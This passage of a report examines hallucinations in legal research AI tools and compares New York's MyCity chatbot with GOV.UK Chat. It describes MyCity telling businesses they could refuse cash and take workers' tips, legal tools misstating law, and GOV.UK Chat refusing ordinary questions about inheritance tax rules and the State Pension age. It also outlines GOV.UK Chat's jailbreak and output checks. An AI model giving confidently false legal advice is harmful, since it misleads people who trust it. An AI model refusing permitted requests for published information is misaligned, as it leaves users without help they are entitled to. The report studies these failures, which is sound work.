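A lawyer who checked the citation would have found nothing wrong at first. *Reynolds* is a real case, the link worked, no court had overturned it, and LexisNexis's citator gave it a positive symbol. The opinion also discusses the undue burden standard, because it describes *Casey*. To find the error, the lawyer would have had to read the passage, notice that it was describing *Casey*, and check whether *Casey* was still good law. With an invented case, the lawyer would have found the problem at the first check,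 because the case could not be found.

Public records of AI errors in court probably overrepresent invented cases. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them in cases where people represented themselves. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable, and that evaluations should reflect this.

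An automatic check can even hide an error. One Westlaw answer included an exception to a legal rule without a citation. The wording matched a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's software removes citations to overruled cases but leaves the sentences based on them. If so, lawyers lose the citation that would have led them to the mistake.

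### What retrieval and restriction changed

Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing it with GPT-4 comes closest to showing what retrieval and a curated collection add to a general model. Overall, Westlaw's tool made 21 (24%) fewer errors than GPT-4. The next table shows where the errors occurred.

| Number of hallucinated answers | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
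| General research (80 questions) | 34 | 16 | 27 | 11 |
| Particular court or recent change (70) | 34 | 13 | 29 | 18 |
| False premise (22) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Simple facts (30) | 17 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

More than half of Westlaw's advantage comes from the last row, where it gave incomplete answers to 23 of the 30 questions. On the 150 questions in the first two rows, which are closest to a lawyer's real work, GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time, Westlaw 37% and Lexis 19%.

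Retrieval didn't help with every kind of question. GPT-4 made only one error on 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. Lexis made none, but Westlaw made nine. These rules probably appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, so retrieval would have added little. GPT-4 did much worse when asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, making 16 errors on 20 questions. Westlaw made five errors on those questions and gave 13 incomplete answers.

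GPT-4 also did well on questions with false premises. Lexis failed both questions about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. In one exchange it credited him with a real case, apparently because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. This category had only 22 questions, so the differences between tools could easily be chance, but they don't suggest that a specialist tool is better at spotting a user's mistake.

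Westlaw's error rate was higher than Lexis's partly because its answers were longer. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the error rates were 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis's rate would rise to about 31% with answers as long as Westlaw's, which would close a little under half of the gap.

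The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the legal tools' advantage, because GPT-4 was told not to hedge and had to cite cases from memory. A general model with web search would have been a stronger baseline. The study also compares finished products, so it can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the curated collection or the companies' other engineering.

### The dispute with the vendors

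The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Critics objected that the researchers had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product. Practical Law is a collection of guides and checklists written by the company's lawyers, and its AI tool can't search cases and statutes directly. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert wrote that the company had designed the tool to decline questions outside this collection. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that the researchers had asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the Practical Law tool didn't correct the premise and gave a false answer. When a law firm's technology specialist put the same question to the Westlaw tool, it corrected the mistake.

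Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then provided access, and the researchers added the tool to the study within days. It hallucinated about twice as often as either product they had already tested.

Colbert's objection to the first comparison between companies is fair. But it makes Practical Law's results more relevant to narrow scope, because the company had restricted this tool the most and intended it to decline. The tool often declined to answer, but it still gave 34 wrong answers, some of which contradicted its own sources. For example, it stated that a person under a domestic violence restraining order could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. According to the article it cited, the appeals court there had held this law unconstitutional.

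Thomson Reuters also objected to the study's questions. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers really ask, and that the study included types they rarely or never ask. In the published counts, Westlaw gave accurate answers 70% of the time or less on every type of question with at least ten examples, so no mix of those types could reach 90% under the study's grading. The company's figure must depend on easier questions within each type, more lenient grading or both. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn preferred the word "errors" to "hallucinations", which people often use only for fabrications.

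LexisNexis also objected, in a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It said that the researchers had not contacted it, that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that it had released a new version in late April, after the tests. It also explained that "hallucination-free" applied to linked citations, meaning that the user could open the source. The company was therefore promising much less than a correct answer, and the *Reynolds* citation would satisfy that promise.

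In the published version, Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers get wrong answers in everyday use. They chose difficult questions to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and only the vendors know what customers usually ask. They also point out that the vendors had published no evidence of their own.

### Newer products and newer general models

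Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT, which could search the web. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. On the questions they answered, the legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal tools averaged 6 points higher than ChatGPT for source quality, but ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest information. All four scored higher than a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

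These scores allow partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was false. They also don't show how Westlaw and Lexis would compare. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing.

Some systems also declined for lack of sources. Alexi reported that it couldn't find the right documents for two questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT each reported this for eight. ChatGPT often then answered from memory, which earned it partial credit. An answer that discloses the missing documents fits the definition of graceful failure used here, and a lawyer may prefer it to a refusal.

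General models have improved a lot since then. Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* in October 2026 with 88.6%. LegalBench mostly tests reasoning about text supplied with the question, so it doesn't measure research. None of these evaluations compares the current Westlaw and Lexis products with a current general model that can search. The 2025 results suggest that general models have caught up with at least some specialist tools on accuracy, but that those tools still find better sources.

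*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, 2026) tested the large vendors' tools on a narrower task, statutory surveys, which collect the law on one point from many states. Westlaw AI was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval system. The errors included missed statutes, confusion between related legal concepts and misread exceptions.

A smaller collection doesn't solve these problems either. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a chosen set of documents. The tool had only a small set of relevant briefs to search, yet 66% of its answers had problems, such as missing the nuances of the legal context. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier error rates because "problems" covers more than false statements.

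Courts have also seen errors in briefs that cite real cases. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer filed briefs prepared with Westlaw's newer assistant, CoCounsel. The authorities were real, but the briefs contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The appeals court ruled in April 2026 that citing real cases did not excuse the lawyer, who had left staff to check the AI's work.

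## Government chatbots in public use

New York City and the United Kingdom have both built chatbots to answer the public's questions from official web pages. Someone who asks one whether a café may keep its waiters' tips usually lacks a lawyer's training to check the answer, and has good reason to trust it because it comes from the government. New York opened its chatbot to everyone within months and relied mainly on warnings. The UK spent more than two years on trials and added several points at which the software can decline to answer.

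### MyCity on cash and tips

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). It ran on Microsoft's AI service. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", as the local newsroom THE CITY (2024) reported.

In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that New York City's business chatbot was giving illegal advice. One answer was that a business could refuse cash, but TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* points out that the city banned cashless businesses in 2020. Another was that an employer could take a cut of workers' tips. New York's labour law forbids this, although some employers may count tips towards the minimum wage.

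The model may have answered the cash question from its general knowledge of American law and missed New York's exception, since federal law lets private businesses refuse cash. This explanation fits the tips answer less well, because federal law also prohibits employers from keeping tips. The published accounts don't show whether the software retrieved the wrong pages, as the legal research tools sometimes did, or misread the right ones.

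Both questions were about running a business in New York, which the city built the chatbot to cover, so even a perfect topic filter would have let them through.

The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged its problems but argued that it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A city spokesperson said that the site told people to use the chatbot only for business-related content and to check its answers. The city also strengthened the disclaimer to tell users to double-check everything through the links provided or on the MyCity Business website, and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The new wording limited how people were supposed to use the answers but did not change the chatbot's stated subject matter.

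A general disclaimer applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it can't help a user decide which ones to doubt. It protects people who check every answer, but they have to do much of the reading the chatbot was supposed to save them. The disclaimer also contradicted the promise of trusted information.

Nearly two years later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. A summary from the New York City Comptroller (2025) adds that it couldn't answer basic questions about city services.

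In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced that the city would end it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported the decision, which came without a removal date. Mamdani presented the shutdown as a way to help close a budget gap. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) puts the chatbot's cost at $500,000 and the gap at $12 billion. The saving would cover about 0.004% of the gap, so the chatbot's reputation probably influenced the decision more than its cost did.

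### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website, GOV.UK, built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, three months before MyCity's launch. It did not open the chatbot to all users of its mobile app until March 2026. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and the government's technical record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, published in October 2025, describe how it works. In outline, a question goes through these steps:

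1. The software looks for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user why.
2. A language model checks whether the user is trying to jailbreak the system.
3. A language model classifies the request and picks a response from a fixed set. It may return a greeting, ask the user to clarify, turn down a request for advice, or go on to look for an answer.
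4. The software searches about 100,000 pages of guidance, split into roughly 700,000 passages. It favours passages that are close in meaning to the question and come from current, authoritative types of page.
5. The model writes an answer from these passages, with instructions to ignore what it learned in training. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance.
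6. Another call to a language model checks the finished answer against a list of things to exclude. If the answer fails, the user gets a refusal instead.
7. If it passes, the user sees the answer with links to the pages behind it.

GDS added the check in step 6 after colleagues tested the system by trying to make it misbehave. According to the design record *Output guardrails* (2024), they found problems that the team didn't think it could solve by giving the model better instructions. The team considered a separate check for each kind of problem but chose a single combined one. This was faster and cheaper, but it made it harder to see why an answer had failed.

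This check mainly concerns the kind of answer the model has written. The developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the check should catch. An answer that states the wrong tax threshold in clear, neutral language could pass. Step 5 does more to prevent such errors because it gives the model the correct page with an instruction to use nothing else, but the model can still misread the page.

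Every check also takes time. Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in testing, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. GDS is considering showing the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its safety checks, because those that need the whole answer would run only after the user had seen part of it.

### Accuracy, usefulness and unanswered questions

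GDS ran an early trial and then two public pilots. The table combines figures from GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) and *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Late 2023 | Web pilot, from November 2024 | App pilot, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | – | 23,838 | 2,670 |
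| Subject | GOV.UK content | Business questions | GOV.UK guidance |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Found it useful | Nearly 70% | – | 73% |
| Satisfied | Just under 65% | – | 64% |

These figures don't show that users came to find the chatbot more useful. The first survey had 157 responses and the app survey had only 45, so the app survey's 73% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. Usefulness ratings are also a poor measure of confident error, because a user who believes a wrong answer may rate it as useful.

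Accuracy rose from 76% at GDS's earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest figures. GDS uses subject experts and automated tools to grade answers, and it counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content. Many of the answers that fail address only part of the question, so the rate of false statements should be lower than 10%.

The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the questions it answered, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got no answer. Some of those 12 may have been sensible abstentions because the guidance was thin or the question too vague. Others were presumably false refusals, but the published figure doesn't separate the two.

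The accounting used earlier remains incomplete because GDS hasn't given q, the share of questions that were out of scope. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, about half of all the questions asked, but these may have been only a sample of the in-scope questions.

GDS also counted 508 jailbreak attempts across the two pilots, about 2% of all questions, and reports that its safeguards stopped every one. That is a good record against deliberate misuse, but it doesn't measure how often honest questions get wrong answers.

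The GDS chatbot reached 90% accuracy across all topics, whereas the 2024 pilot covered business questions. As with XCON, a wider scope did not prevent good results. But the chatbot's model, retrieval and checks also changed, and GDS credits both its data scientists and better models, so the figures don't show how the wider scope affected accuracy.

One reader of GDS's blog suggested that a small model that knew only the relevant information would be enough. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that the team had tested a range of models and used smaller ones wherever possible. He told another reader that the team chose the main model for its accuracy at an acceptable speed. GDS also states that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it gives no scores for those assistants and doesn't say whether they could search the web. Without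 these details, the claim is hard to use as evidence for restricting a model to a chosen collection.

### What testers made of the refusals

Ruby Flanagan, a writer for the consumer organisation Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. It replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On her third attempt, it replied that the response did not meet the content guidelines, because it might be unclear or misleading or might offer professional advice, and suggested rephrasing. She asked instead how to reduce the value of her estate for inheritance tax purposes, and it refused again.

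The messages suggest that two parts of the system blocked her requests. The early replies seem to come from step 3, where the model recognises a request for advice. The third seems to come from step 6, which would mean that the model had written an answer and the software withheld it. Nobody outside GDS can tell whether that answer was wrong.

These refusals were probably correct under GDS's own rule that the chatbot should not give advice. But GOV.UK publishes the rules on gifts and inheritance tax, and a user who wanted them could fairly call this a false refusal. It is hard for a user to see the line between explaining a rule and advising someone how to use it. The suggestion to rephrase made this harder, since it implied that the wording was the problem. An offer to explain the rules on gifts would have followed the policy and still helped the user.

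GDS had warned in the 2024 design record that wrongly blocked answers would make the chatbot less useful and that the team would need to watch how often this happened. The team began with a single message for every failed check, so users would not learn which rule the answer had broken.

Some unhelpful replies come from poor retrieval or an overcautious reading of the question. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* describes a review of 200 real questions and answers from a retrieval system that covered all of GOV.UK. One user asked for the State Pension age. The system replied that it didn't have this information and linked to a page where the user could check, although the answer for most people at the time was 66. Another user asked for a Scout group's accounts and got suggestions about freedom of information requests, when a link to the public register of charities would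 have helped more.

Kowalczyk recommends that a chatbot ask a clarifying question before trying to answer. GDS added this step to GOV.UK Chat after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they had phrased a question. Clarifying questions may reduce errors as well as refusals, because most hallucinations in the 2023 trial were responses to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The 88% answer rate dates from after this change, and GDS has not published the earlier rate alongside it, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

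The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) found the opposite problem when it tested tax questions in 2026. One answer began with a line that looked definitive and only later suggested checking whether the user's income was above a threshold. Someone who stopped reading after the first line could have reached the wrong conclusion. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% for tax, one of the subjects people ask about most, although its sample was much smaller than GDS's. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can do worse on tax than it does overall. If 30% of questions were about tax and the chatbot got 75% of those right (invented figures), it would still average 90% by getting about 96% of the other questions right.

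### Deciding where the boundary lies

New York defined its chatbot's scope by subject, so any business question was in scope whether or not the city's pages answered it well. GOV.UK Chat's scope depends on what government departments have published and on GDS's rule against advice, so the software can search for a relevant passage and decline to answer if it finds none. The people who write the guidance therefore partly control what the chatbot can answer. GDS (2025) told departments that the chatbot could only be as good as their content. If a department leaves an old page online, the chatbot may repeat it.

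### Warnings that people misunderstand

Both governments warn users about mistakes and link to official pages. GDS also tested whether people understood its warnings, and at first many did not. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some believed the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK. Others thought errors could only come from their own badly worded questions, or that they would spot any error themselves.

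Neither text on the start page nor a separate page that users saw before starting corrected these beliefs. GDS then put the warnings into the chat as a series of timed messages, which explained that the chatbot could present false information confidently. Even then, just under 80% of participants in a study designed to test the warnings understood that answers could be inaccurate.

The app version is shorter. New users see three screens on the chatbot's purpose and scope, the risk of mistakes, and the use of their data, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The 80% figure comes from the longer version, so it may not apply to current users.

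### Nobody to take over the conversation

A refusal is more useful if it leads to someone who can help. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, but GOV.UK Chat can't yet transfer them to one. GDS plans to let it pass users to a department's customer support within the same conversation, but for now it can offer only links and contact details. MyCity's disclaimer likewise sent people to web pages.

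The comments under GDS's blog posts show demand for help with individual cases. Readers asked GDS to change a phone number, cancel a visa application and find an adviser for a tax return. Making the chatbot more accurate would not solve these problems, because they need someone with access to the person's file. GDS staff replied with the contact pages of the right departments, which is roughly what a good refusal from the chatbot would do.

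### Finding errors after launch

In New York, journalists reported the chatbot's errors five months after the launch, and the city's auditors examined it later. GDS uses automated tools to track live conversations and flag possible problems for staff to review, and its system keeps questions and answers for 12 months. Digital's maintenance group for XCON could rely on technicians to notice many bad plans, but a person who receives wrong advice about benefits may never find out. GDS therefore has to check for errors even in answers that nobody has complained about.

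GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in the first seven weeks after the soft launch in March 2026, and that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the pilot. At that level of performance, and assuming half of the questions were in scope, about 660 answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete. In August 2026 GDS still described the chatbot as experimental. It was available only in the app, with tests planned for the website.

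There isn't enough public evidence to compare the two chatbots' error rates fairly. The Markup published examples of MyCity's wrong answers, but nobody has published the share of ordinary users' questions that it got wrong. GDS's 90% figure comes from its own graders, who counted incomplete answers as failures, and the reviews by LITRG and Which? were too small to check it. The chatbots also ran on different models and answered questions about different laws. For a fair comparison, independent graders would need to check each chatbot's answers to a random sample of real questions and count false statements, incomplete answers and refusals separately.
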